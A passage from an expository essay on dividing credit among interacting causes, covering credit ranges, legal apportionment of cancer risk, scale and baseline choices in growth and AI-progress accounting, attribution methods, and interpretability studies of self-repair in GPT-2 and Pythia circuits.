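- *Symmetry of causal changes*: if the first cause gets credit for bringing about the second, it gets matching blame when it prevents the second.

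He proves that these allow exactly the rules of the form

$$\begin{aligned}
\psi_1 &= D_1 + \lambda_1 I + \lambda_2 X_D + \lambda_3 X_I,\\
\psi_2 &= D_2 + (1-\lambda_1) I + (1-\lambda_2) X_D + (1-\lambda_3) X_I,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are the two credits and each $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1. In the bakery, with the oven as the first cause, $D_1$ is the oven's solo effect of 20. $D_2$ is the baker's solo effect of 10 if the baker would have been there anyway. If the baker came because of the oven, the 10 moves to $I$, the *indirect effect*, and both have a claim to it. The interaction of 70 appears as $X_D$ if the baker would have been there anyway, and as $X_I$ if the oven brought the baker.

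Each cause therefore gets everything it produced alone, and the rest is open to any split. Weitze recommends reporting the lowest and highest credit that these rules allow:

| | First cause | Second cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bread stall and newspaper stand | 20 | 10 |
| Oven, with a baker who is there anyway | 20 to 90 | 10 to 80 |
| Oven, with a baker who comes because of it | 20 to 100 | 0 to 80 |
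| Two ovens (OR) | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Pure AND | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

These ranges remain even if we know every figure in the table of takings. When the oven brought the baker, the different versions of the Shapley value gave the oven anything from 50 to 100, all within the range of 20 to 100.

The requirements do exclude some popular rules. Many advertisers use *last-touch attribution*, which gives all the credit to the last advertisement a customer saw, even if only the first one had any effect. The second requirement rules this out, along with the version of SHAP that credits a feature the model ignores.

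Weitze's result shows that Lewontin's objection to dividing credit is stronger in some cases than in others. When two men each lay bricks, the range of possible credit for each man shrinks to a single number. When one man mixes mortar and the other lays bricks, the wall needs both men (a pure AND), so each man's credit can be anything from nothing to the whole wall. The bakery lies in between. Anyone who accepts the four requirements must give the oven at least 20, so it is too strong to say that every division is equally arbitrary.

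Weitze sees the ranges as a way to describe a system simply, for instance to readers whose decisions aren't yet known. He doesn't recommend using the ranges to make decisions. A firm that can work out its best advertising budget directly should do so, and one budget may be clearly best even when the ranges are wide.

### Dividing responsibility for a harm

A court can't always give only a range, because it may have to decide who pays. Luo and colleagues discuss a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about a cancer that followed both background and workplace exposure to asbestos. The workplace exposure had raised the risk by only about 18%, but the court assigned it full responsibility because it had "materially increased the risk".

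Luo and colleagues propose a more systematic method for a worker who smoked, worked with asbestos and already has lung cancer. They start from the *causal type* of the case, which is the list of what would have happened with both exposures, with either one alone and with neither. A rule then assigns responsibility within each type:

| Causal type | Smoking | Asbestos | Background | Share of such patients |
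|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer needed both exposures | 50% | 50% | 0% | 67–79% |
| Either exposure was enough | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0–12% |
| Only smoking mattered | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6–18% |
| Only asbestos mattered | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0–12% |
| Cancer would have occurred anyway | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3% |

Nobody can observe a patient's type, so they take the average over the types, weighted by how common each is among patients with the same exposures and the disease. With $R(t)$ for a cause's responsibility in type $t$ and $\pi(t)$ for the share of patients of that type, the cause's *average causal responsibility* is

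$$R = \sum_t R(t)\,\pi(t).$$

The method assumes that smoking and asbestos exposure don't influence each other, that neither ever prevents cancer, and that people with different exposures would otherwise have had the same risks, at least after allowing for known differences such as age. Under these assumptions, the four observed risks are enough to calculate the result, even though they don't determine how common each type is. If the first two types in the table each grow by one percentage point, the next two each shrink by one, and the changes in smoking's responsibility cancel. Smoking's share is

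$$\frac{4.51 + 0.95 - 0.67 - 0.12}{2 \times 4.51} = 51.8\%.$$

Asbestos gets 45.6% and background causes get 2.7%. The shares for smoking and asbestos equal their Shapley values in the table of risks, divided by the total risk, because the rule splits responsibility equally between the two exposures whenever both contribute.

Other rules give different shares from the same data. If background vulnerability counts as partly responsible in every type, smoking gets 33%, asbestos 30% and background causes 37%. If exposure at work counts as more blameworthy, asbestos gets 56–57% and smoking 40–41%. If smoking is given more weight, its share is 61–62%. The last two rules give ranges because the unknown numbers no longer cancel. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to lawyers and other experts.

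The 51.8% figure reflects two kinds of ignorance. One is about the patient's type, which is a matter of fact. Better medical evidence could show that a particular cancer would have occurred without asbestos but not without smoking, and smoking's share under the equal-split rule would then be 100%. The refusal to assign shares goes too far here, because interaction across a population doesn't imply that every individual case needed both causes.

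The other concerns how to split credit for a cancer that needed both exposures, as at least two thirds of these cancers did if the assumptions hold. Even if doctors could identify such a patient with certainty, the equal split would come from the rule. Lewontin's objection still applies here. A court may have good reasons to make a negligent employer pay 60% instead of 50%, but those reasons concern who ought to pay. No further facts about how the tumour developed would show that one figure was closer to the truth.

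## Compared with what: baselines, scales and ways of writing the function

A court that splits liability equally states its rule, but analysts usually make other choices before they apply any rule. They choose a scale for measuring the effect, a baseline state to compare it with, and a formula for how the causes combine. If these choices determine how credit is divided, the division reflects the analyst's decisions as much as how the causes work.

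### Levels or logarithms

Suppose a country's productivity doubles and its capital per worker quadruples. With the production function used earlier, $y = A k^{0.3}$, and output per worker starting at 1, the table is:

| | Old capital | Four times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Old productivity | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| Doubled productivity | 2.00 | 3.03 |

Output rises by 2.03. Productivity alone adds 1.00, capital alone adds 0.52, and the remaining 0.52 is interaction. Productivity's share is 49% by its solo effect, 75% by its removal effect and 62% by the Shapley value. An economist who takes logarithms of the same figures gets

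$$\ln 3.03 = \ln 2 + 0.3 \ln 4, \qquad 1.11 = 0.69 + 0.42.$$

Now there is no interaction. Productivity gets 62.5%, capital gets 37.5%, and every method agrees.

The case for logarithms is that these causes change output proportionally. Doubling productivity doubles output whether the country has much capital or little, so one number describes its effect. If output doubles in each of two successive decades, logarithms also give both decades equal weight, while in levels the second contributes twice as much as the first.

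The case for using levels rather than logarithms is that people depend on the amount of output. VanderWeele and Knol's drug multiplies the cure rate by the same factor in both groups of patients, so it has no interaction on the logarithmic scale. But a hospital choosing whom to treat has to count cures, so it needs to work in levels.

Without a purpose of this kind, an analyst can sometimes remove an interaction by relabelling the outcomes. The bakery's takings were 0, 10, 20 and 100. If we relabel them 0, 1, 2 and 3, the order stays the same, but the oven adds 2 and the baker adds 1 whether or not the other is there, so the oven gets 67% of the credit. Relabelling them 0, 1, 9 and 10 also removes the interaction, but gives the oven 90%. Neither scale is useful to the owner, who has to pay the bills in money.

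Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the outcomes. In a pure AND, each cause alone changes nothing, so its effect alone is zero on every such scale. Northcott's greenhouse raised the yield of the old strain and lowered that of the new one, and these effects have opposite signs on every such scale. Both interactions are facts about the causes, unlike the one in the growth example, which is partly due to the units.

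This is most awkward for people who report interactions separately, because even the sign of an interaction can change. Suppose two words in a prompt each raise a network's margin for one answer over another by 2, and their effects add. Researchers often convert such a margin $m$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-m})$. If the margin starts at −4, the probability rises from 2% to 12% with either word and to 50% with both, so the words look like complements, with an interaction of 28 percentage points. If it starts at 0, the probability rises from 50% to 88% with either word and to 98% with both, so the words look like substitutes, with an interaction of −28 points.

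On a single prompt, ranking parts by their removal effects gives the same result on any scale that preserves order, because every removal starts from the same intact output. With three or more causes, though, a change of scale can reverse the order of two Shapley values. In reinforcement learning, the scale is part of the goal. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 20 and a coin flip between 1 and 100. It should take the coin flip if the designer wants the highest average amount, and the certain 20 if the designer rewards the logarithm of that amount.

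### Algorithms or computing power

Language models have improved partly because developers have used more *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training, and partly because they have found better algorithms. How the credit is divided between the two affects forecasts of what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified notation, it is

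$$L = \frac{p}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-at} + \frac{q}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-bt},$$

where $L$ is the model's error in predicting the next word, $N$ its number of parameters (adjustable numbers), $D$ the amount of training text and $t$ the year. The other letters are constants. The formula treats a year of better algorithms as equivalent to a fixed percentage more parameters and text, however large the model is. On this basis, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.

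Between 2014 and 2023, that would make algorithms 22,000 times as efficient, while the compute in the largest training runs grew about a millionfold, for a combined factor of 22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, compute gets 58% of the credit with these rounded figures, and slightly under two-thirds according to Ho and colleagues. On a linear scale, algorithms alone would have produced a factor of 22,000 and compute alone a factor of a million, so more than 99.99% of the 22 billion comes from their interaction. The Shapley value would then split the credit almost exactly in half, as it would for any two factors this large.

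Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values directly from the fitted formula, with *perplexity*, the exponential of $L$, as the effect to divide. Larger models and more data got 60–95% of the credit and algorithms got 5–40%, depending on which two models they compared. Scaling's share of the improvement up to GPT-3 is 81% measured from a 2012 network, 89% from a 2016 network and 93% from a 2018 transformer. The figures differ because a later starting point leaves out the inventions before it, so scaling's share can only be stated relative to a starting point.

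The bigger problem is the assumption that an algorithm helps equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues warned that this might be false, and versions of their formula without that assumption fitted the data nearly as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same assumption in a later estimate because there was too little data to test it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained their own models to test this. They started with a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate factors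 gives 21.7, so these improvements partly replace one another.

They then trained LSTMs, modern transformers and transformers with older components at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The two kinds of transformer improved with compute at nearly the same rate, but the LSTMs improved more slowly. With $T$ for training compute, and leaving out the error that no model can avoid, the error fell as $T^{-0.093}$ for modern transformers and as $T^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with compute $T$, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

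$$T^{\,0.093/0.067} = T^{\,1.39}.$$

The transformer's advantage grows as $T^{0.39}$, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute.

The change in how developers divide compute between network size and training text also matters more at larger scales. The "Kaplan" recipe of 2020 favoured bigger networks, while the "Chinchilla" recipe of 2022 increased both equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using published formulas, assuming that developers had followed each recipe in turn.

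Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch to transformers is worth a factor of 352, the Chinchilla recipe 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. (The first version of the paper extrapolated to the larger runs of 2025 and put their share above 90%.)

Algorithms and compute are therefore complements even in logarithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, has an example that shows what follows. Developers switch from LSTMs to transformers once, then only add compute, and the transformer's advantage grows tenfold as they do. If the advantage starts at 10 and compute grows by a factor of 1,000, the compute that an LSTM would need for the same performance is:

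| | Old compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 1,000 |
| Transformer | 10 | 100,000 |

In powers of ten, the four cells are 0, 3, 1 and 5. Compute alone contributes 3, the transformer alone contributes 1, and the remaining 1 comes from their interaction. The transformer's share is 20% at the old level of compute, 40% at the new level and 30% by the Shapley value. A growth account that followed the historical order would give it 20%, because the switch to the transformer came before the increase in compute. Measuring algorithmic progress by the advantage over LSTMs would show a tenfold gain after the switch, even though the example assumes that no algorithm improved in that time.

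Gundlach and colleagues find the same dependence in their own extrapolation. They take a series of transformers with growing compute and a *mixture-of-experts* design, which uses only some of the network's parts for each word. The algorithms in this series improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers is always a factor of 2, so the rate of progress with that baseline is zero.

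*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares measured algorithmic progress with Solow's residual because researchers calculate both by subtraction. The usual model makes capability the product of algorithms and compute, $A \cdot T$. The paper accepts that this is wrong and considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms stop helping once $A$ exceeds $T$, so capability can't rise above $T^2$ unless compute grows. It also suggests that compute may influence algorithms. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. The algorithms would then be partly an induced cause, and researchers with a fixed supply of compute might have found different ones.

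Responding in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that almost all existing estimates were misleading because they left out scale dependence and better data. But Ho objects that the results from small LSTM experiments are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude by Gundlach and colleagues. Their own checks support this worry. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 instead of 3,360, although the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Ho adds that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does.

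The 2024 study counted better data as part of algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of data and model design by training small models with combinations of seven designs and seven data sets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and better designs had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7.

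Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because a model that just adds an effect of the design to an effect of the data explains 88% of the variance in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, designs improved efficiency by 1.24 times a year and data by 1.51 times. Independent gains would multiply to 1.87, but the joint improvement was only 1.57. Over six years that is a factor of about 15 instead of 44. Data and design are therefore close to additive in scores but clearly substitutes in the logarithm of compute. The 88% is a rough figure, because the scores are noisy and Patel and Han trained only one model for each combination in the grid.

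Other estimates differ partly because they compare different models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000 times while algorithms shared by all developers became 7.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, compute gets 81% of their combined credit. But the compute required for a given capability differed by up to 61 times between developers, so this share depends on whose algorithms are counted. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) follows the most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025, includes training after the initial phase, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 16–60 times a year, compared with about 3 in the 2024 study.

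A specific question usually determines which of these comparisons to use. A government that wants to know what better algorithms could achieve under a cap on compute needs their effect at a fixed level of compute, which in the table is 1 power of ten at the old level. A company that wants to know what it would lose by going back to LSTMs today needs the effect at the new level, which is 2 powers of ten. Asking what share of the progress was due to the transformer doesn't determine which comparison to use, so a historian who asks this should report the range from 20% to 40%.

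### Zeros and borrowed values

Baselines matter even when causes don't interact. The owner of the bread stall loses 20 by closing it but nothing by replacing it with another stall that brings in 20. Ablation raises the same issue, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) has a clear example.

Its author, Ömer Tekin Yavuz, asked a small language model which of two cities was a country's capital and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and no pair interacted. Zeroing the same group on ten new questions cut the margin by 24%. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

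Yavuz then replaced their activations with the values the same neurons took on other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1% or less. The neurons' activations had a typical size of 2.53 but typically differed from their average by only 0.12, so values from questions about other countries were nearly the same as the originals. Zeroing removed a steady signal that the model relies on for all these questions. There was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

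The two baselines sometimes agree. Yavuz also used questions that require two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and from there to the villain Scar. In a somewhat larger model, Yavuz used zeroing to choose a group of neurons. Replacing their values with zeros cut the median margin by 131%, and replacing them with values from other questions cut it by 137%, so these neurons did respond to the content of the question. (A cut of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong answer.)

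Replacing the neurons' values with zeros suits someone who plans to delete the neurons, while replacing them with values from other questions suits someone who wants to know where a model stores a fact. Reporting only "the effect of removing these neurons" omits which replacement was used, and that choice determines whether the measured effect is 27% or nothing.

Methods that divide credit among inputs need a baseline too. Integrated gradients, for example, gives no credit to pixels that match the baseline. In a photograph of a black cat in snow, a black baseline therefore gives the cat's black pixels no credit, and a white baseline gives the white snow none. The black baseline is a poor choice for explaining how the network recognised the cat, but the formula allows it.

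Learning agents are less sensitive to the baseline. Changing the default action in a difference reward can make the signal noisier, but as long as the other agents' actions stay fixed, it doesn't change which of the agent's actions gets the most credit.

### The same function, written differently

Credit can also depend on how the function is written. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) passes credit from a network's output back through each calculation to the inputs. At a multiplication, a recent version for transformers gives half the credit to each factor. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24.

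If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which then splits into 6 and 6. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the input $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. With a baseline of zero, the methods compare as follows:

| | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
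| Shapley value and integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Removal effect | 24 | 24 | 24 |

You et al. found the same problem in two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but performed their matrix multiplications in a different order. For each image, the researchers correlated the pixels' credits in one network with their credits in the other. The average correlation was 0.79 for LRP and 1 for both integrated gradients and removal effects. Ordinary transformers have another operation between these multiplications, so the multiplications can't simply be regrouped. The experiment demonstrates a flaw in the LRP rule but doesn't measure how much the flaw distorts credit in a large language model.

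A researcher who studies a network's internal parts could reply that the order of calculation is real. One network has a part that holds $2 \times 3 = 6$ and the other has a part that holds $3 \times 4 = 12$, so an account of those parts should differ between the two. But the networks give the same output for every possible input, so the difference between 6 and 12 can't describe anything about how the inputs affect the output.

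The Shapley value passes this test but depends on what counts as one cause. For the earlier box with a square base, it gave half the volume to the height and half to the side of the base. If we list width and depth as separate causes, each dimension gets a third, so the base gets two thirds. The straight-path method gives the height a third and the base two thirds either way. Anyone using Shapley values for a neural network has to make the same kind of choice, such as whether a word that the model processes in two pieces is one player or two. One reason to treat the word as one player is that deleting the whole word is a change an editor could actually make.

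Growth accounts change with the equation as well. In the example at the start of this section, productivity doubled and capital per worker quadrupled, and the usual equation gave productivity 62.5% of the growth. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare's version uses capital per unit of output, which rose only 1.32 times because output rose too. It gives productivity

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.7 \times 1.11} = 89\%$$

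and capital 11%. Both equations fit the same history exactly.

These equations correspond to different questions, unlike the two ways of bracketing a product. The usual one is for asking how output would have grown if capital had stayed at its old level, and the other is for asking how it would have grown without the new technology. The second gives the right answer only if people would have kept investing the same fraction of a smaller output, and evidence such as Abramovitz's income shares can help us judge whether they would have.

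## How strongly the parts of real networks depend on each other

Measurements show that the parts of some trained networks are nearly independent, like the bread stall and the newspaper stand, so their removal effects, solo effects and Shapley values nearly agree, and the choice between them hardly matters. In other networks, a part's interaction with the rest of the network can be several times as large as its removal effect. The most detailed evidence comes from one task in GPT-2 small, which researchers have studied more closely than almost any other behaviour of a language model.

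### A circuit for choosing a name

The task is the one with Mary and John: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers call it *indirect object identification*, because the missing word is the indirect object, the person who gets the drink. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads that does this in roughly three steps:

1. Nine heads in the first seven layers detect that "John" occurs twice, and where.
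2. Four heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Three *name movers* read the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

Ten more heads act near the end of the network. Two are *negative name movers*, which make the right name less likely. The other eight are *backup name movers*, which Wang and colleagues identified by their effect on the answer once the main name movers were removed.

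Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts to measure both effects of every head. In each pair, the second prompt has all the names replaced by unrelated ones. The figures below show how much a head changes the margin of "Mary" over "John", in logits. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Solo effect | Removal effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
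| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | Steers away from "John" | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |

Adding L9H9 alone to the run with unrelated names has the largest effect of any of the 144 heads, but removing it from the intact model has an effect only about a ninth as large. For L9H6, the sign changes too, since adding it alone and removing it from the intact model both make the model favor "Mary" more. The early heads behave like inputs to an AND gate. L5H5 has almost no effect alone, because the prompt with unrelated names has no repetition for the circuit to use, but removing it from the intact model seriously harms performance.

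The two rankings therefore miss different heads. The top 26 heads by removal effect include all nine early heads but not L9H6, which ranks 142nd. The top 26 by solo effect include all three name movers but only one of the nine early heads. L9H9 ranks first by solo effect but twelfth by removal effect, and four of the backups fall from between 4th and 12th to between 15th and 128th.

These are averages over prompts, and the effects vary a lot from one prompt to another. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the solo effect is larger than its average.

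### The choice of prompts

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' rank correlations between the heads' removal effects and solo effects vary widely with the second prompt, the task and the model:

| Model | Task and difference between the prompts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Grammar, one word singular or plural | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | Mary and John, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small | Gender bias | 0.603 |
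| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than, a different starting year | 0.513 |
| GPT-2 small | Mary and John, all names replaced | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium | Mary and John, all names replaced | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Greater-Than, a different starting year | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should give endings above 32 a higher probability than other endings.

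Similar prompts make the rankings agree, but they can also make both rankings omit part of the circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, none of the circuit's four induction heads (which help detect repetition) were in the top 26 of the removal ranking. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when all the names are replaced. Both prompts in the swapped pair repeat a name, so comparing them probably cancels out much of these heads' effect.

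### Removing several parts together

Interactions matter most to someone who wants to predict what happens when several parts fail. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, where the intact margin was 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

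Within each group, the joint loss is roughly the sum of the individual losses. The interaction is between the groups, because each can perform much of the other's function. A researcher who removed only the name movers would conclude that they account for about a tenth of the margin. Removing all eleven heads reduces the margin by half, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was about equal to the sum, so not every set of heads interacts this strongly.

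The Greater-Than task has a milder case. Besides attention heads, each layer has a block of neurons called an MLP. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, about 24% more than the sum. For MLP 0 and MLP 2, the joint drop is instead 0.391 less than the sum, because MLP 2 relies on what MLP 0 produces. A single circuit can therefore contain both redundancy and dependence, and removing all its MLPs at once would show only the net effect.

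The largest discrepancy involves the whole network. Removing all 144 heads lowers the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by removing only the 26 in the circuit. Removing all the heads also did less damage in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Removing the other 118 heads lowers the margin by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone. Treating the loss from removing the circuit as its share of the network's performance would therefore give a share above 100%.

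### Finding the backups

Removing the three name movers has so little effect because of *self-repair*, the tendency of a network's other parts to make up for an ablated part. Gong and colleagues' method for finding backups, *conditional co-ablation*, ranks each of the other 141 heads by how much the effect of removing it grows once the name movers are gone. The method measures each effect by the change in the model's predictions over all possible next words, so it doesn't require the right answer. It also doesn't require testing every combination of heads, because the change in a head's effect captures all its interactions with the removed heads, including those among more than two heads.

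Ranking heads only by their effect in the damaged model, without comparing it with the intact model, scored 0.76 at picking out the known backups. The full method scored 0.94. The simpler ranking does worse because heads that were important all along also rank highly. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The method's results therefore depend on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

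Its top eight heads include only four of the eight known backups on average. But when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held these top eight heads at their original activations, so they couldn't respond, the margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the known backups were held fixed instead. This suggests that the list of known backups is incomplete.

The heads' direct contributions to the output support this. The name movers add 2.52 to the margin. Removing them raises the known backups' contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the remaining 133 heads from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.17. These gains replace about nine tenths of the loss, and slightly more than half of the replacement comes from heads outside the list of known backups.

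But some heads on the list hardly act as backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Another head, L10H2, acts more like a backup, since the effect of removing it rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from their methods, because Gong and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from prompts with other names.

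### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues think that many apparent backups oppose the main part all along, rather than staying idle until something breaks. They call these parts *counterweights* and say that each one pushes against the main signal in proportion to the signal's strength.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that separates true from false. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of this signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much 81 later parts contributed to the right verdict. A part that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise. A counterweight should follow a straight line,

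$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

with a negative slope $\gamma$. Of the 81 parts, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. The other 16 were relays, which pass the signal on. Lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91.

They chose the 81 parts because those parts write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, though, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' own data also fit a gradual response. As they turned the name movers down in four equal steps, the output of the known backups grew by almost the same amount at each step, reaching 15% above normal.

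If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair needs a different explanation, but the effect of removing one part still depends on the state of another. Suppose a counterweight contributes 1 on its own and has a slope of −3. When the main signal is intact, the counterweight contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so removing it helps the model, but when the signal is neutral it contributes 1, so removing it hurts.

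### Networks with little interaction

Some networks have almost no interactions between their parts. Researchers can compile a short program into a transformer's weights so that they know the model's mechanism exactly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such models from a collection for testing interpretability methods. In 99 of them, every interaction between a part and its bypass was zero to within rounding error. The compiler stores each program variable in separate directions of the residual stream, so effects usually add. Trained networks don't separate information as cleanly, so compiled models are a poor test of whether a method can handle interactions.

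A biological model seems to show widespread redundancy instead. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines Geneformer, a transformer that takes in the activity of genes in a single cell. Kendiukhov ablated its internal features in pairs and triplets and measured the effects on features in a later layer. On average, the joint effect was 74% of the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 59% for triplets. Of 5,000 triplet effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and only seven (0.14%) were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that the model has no AND-like mechanisms at this level.

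This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. He tested only eight triplets, and seven of them combined features from the same biological pathway, where redundancy is most likely. The one triplet that mixed pathways produced four of the seven exceptions.

How effects are measured may also matter. Elsewhere in the paper, Kendiukhov divides an effect's average size by its variation between cells. If he did the same here, effects that add perfectly could look redundant. Combining three equal effects that vary independently multiplies the average by 3 but the variation by $\sqrt{3}$, so the joint score is $\sqrt{3}$ times a single score, or 58% of the sum of the three. For pairs, the figure would be 71%. Both figures are close to what he found.

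### Additive effects with a threshold

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* has the most complete test of neurons. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The two-step questions are a harder test of additivity than the questions about capitals. One asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" can change the model's answer from Scar to Simba.

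In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, estimating the combined effect of a subset of neurons as about 80% of the sum of their separate effects explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons exceeded the threshold for counting an interaction.

However, Yavuz set that threshold high, at three or more times the numerical noise (at least 0.4 to 1.5 logits, depending on the model), so many smaller interactions could have gone uncounted. The selection also favoured neurons with large individual effects, so it could easily have left out neurons that work only in combination with others.

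Even additive neurons can be substitutes if the outcome is the answer instead of the margin. Suppose the model's margin for Scar is 3 logits, and two separate sets of neurons each lower it by 4. Their effects on the margin add, but either set is enough to change the answer, so the table for the answer is an OR. In Yavuz's data, the full group changed the answer in 28 questions, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 questions where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results. The statement "these neurons are necessary for the answer" can therefore be false just because the original margin was small.

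### Larger models

The largest model in any of these studies has 12 billion parameters, and none covers a frontier model. The best evidence on the effect of size comes from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), which tested six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Mary-and-John task. All six were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them are mostly due to size.

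In each model, Gupta and colleagues removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to reduce its direct support by 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, the other parts more than compensated, and the margin rose by 0.05 logits. In the largest, the margin fell by 0.38 logits.

Much of the difference comes from *copy suppression* heads, which lower the score of whichever name is in the lead. When support for the right name falls, these heads suppress it less, which offsets some of the drop. The offset can be large in the smallest model, where they lower the right name's score by about 1.1 logits, but in the largest model they lower it by only 0.2.

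Self-repair persists in the 12-billion-parameter model, but it restores less of the loss than in small models. Damage of 0.85 logits lowered the margin by only 0.58. The margin fell by 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues stopped the most responsive of the other heads from adjusting, and by 1.02 when they also froze the copy suppression heads.

A compression method may therefore look harmless in a small model only because of self-repair that a larger model lacks. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of these heads at low precision, 55% of the damage reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, though the share didn't rise steadily in between.

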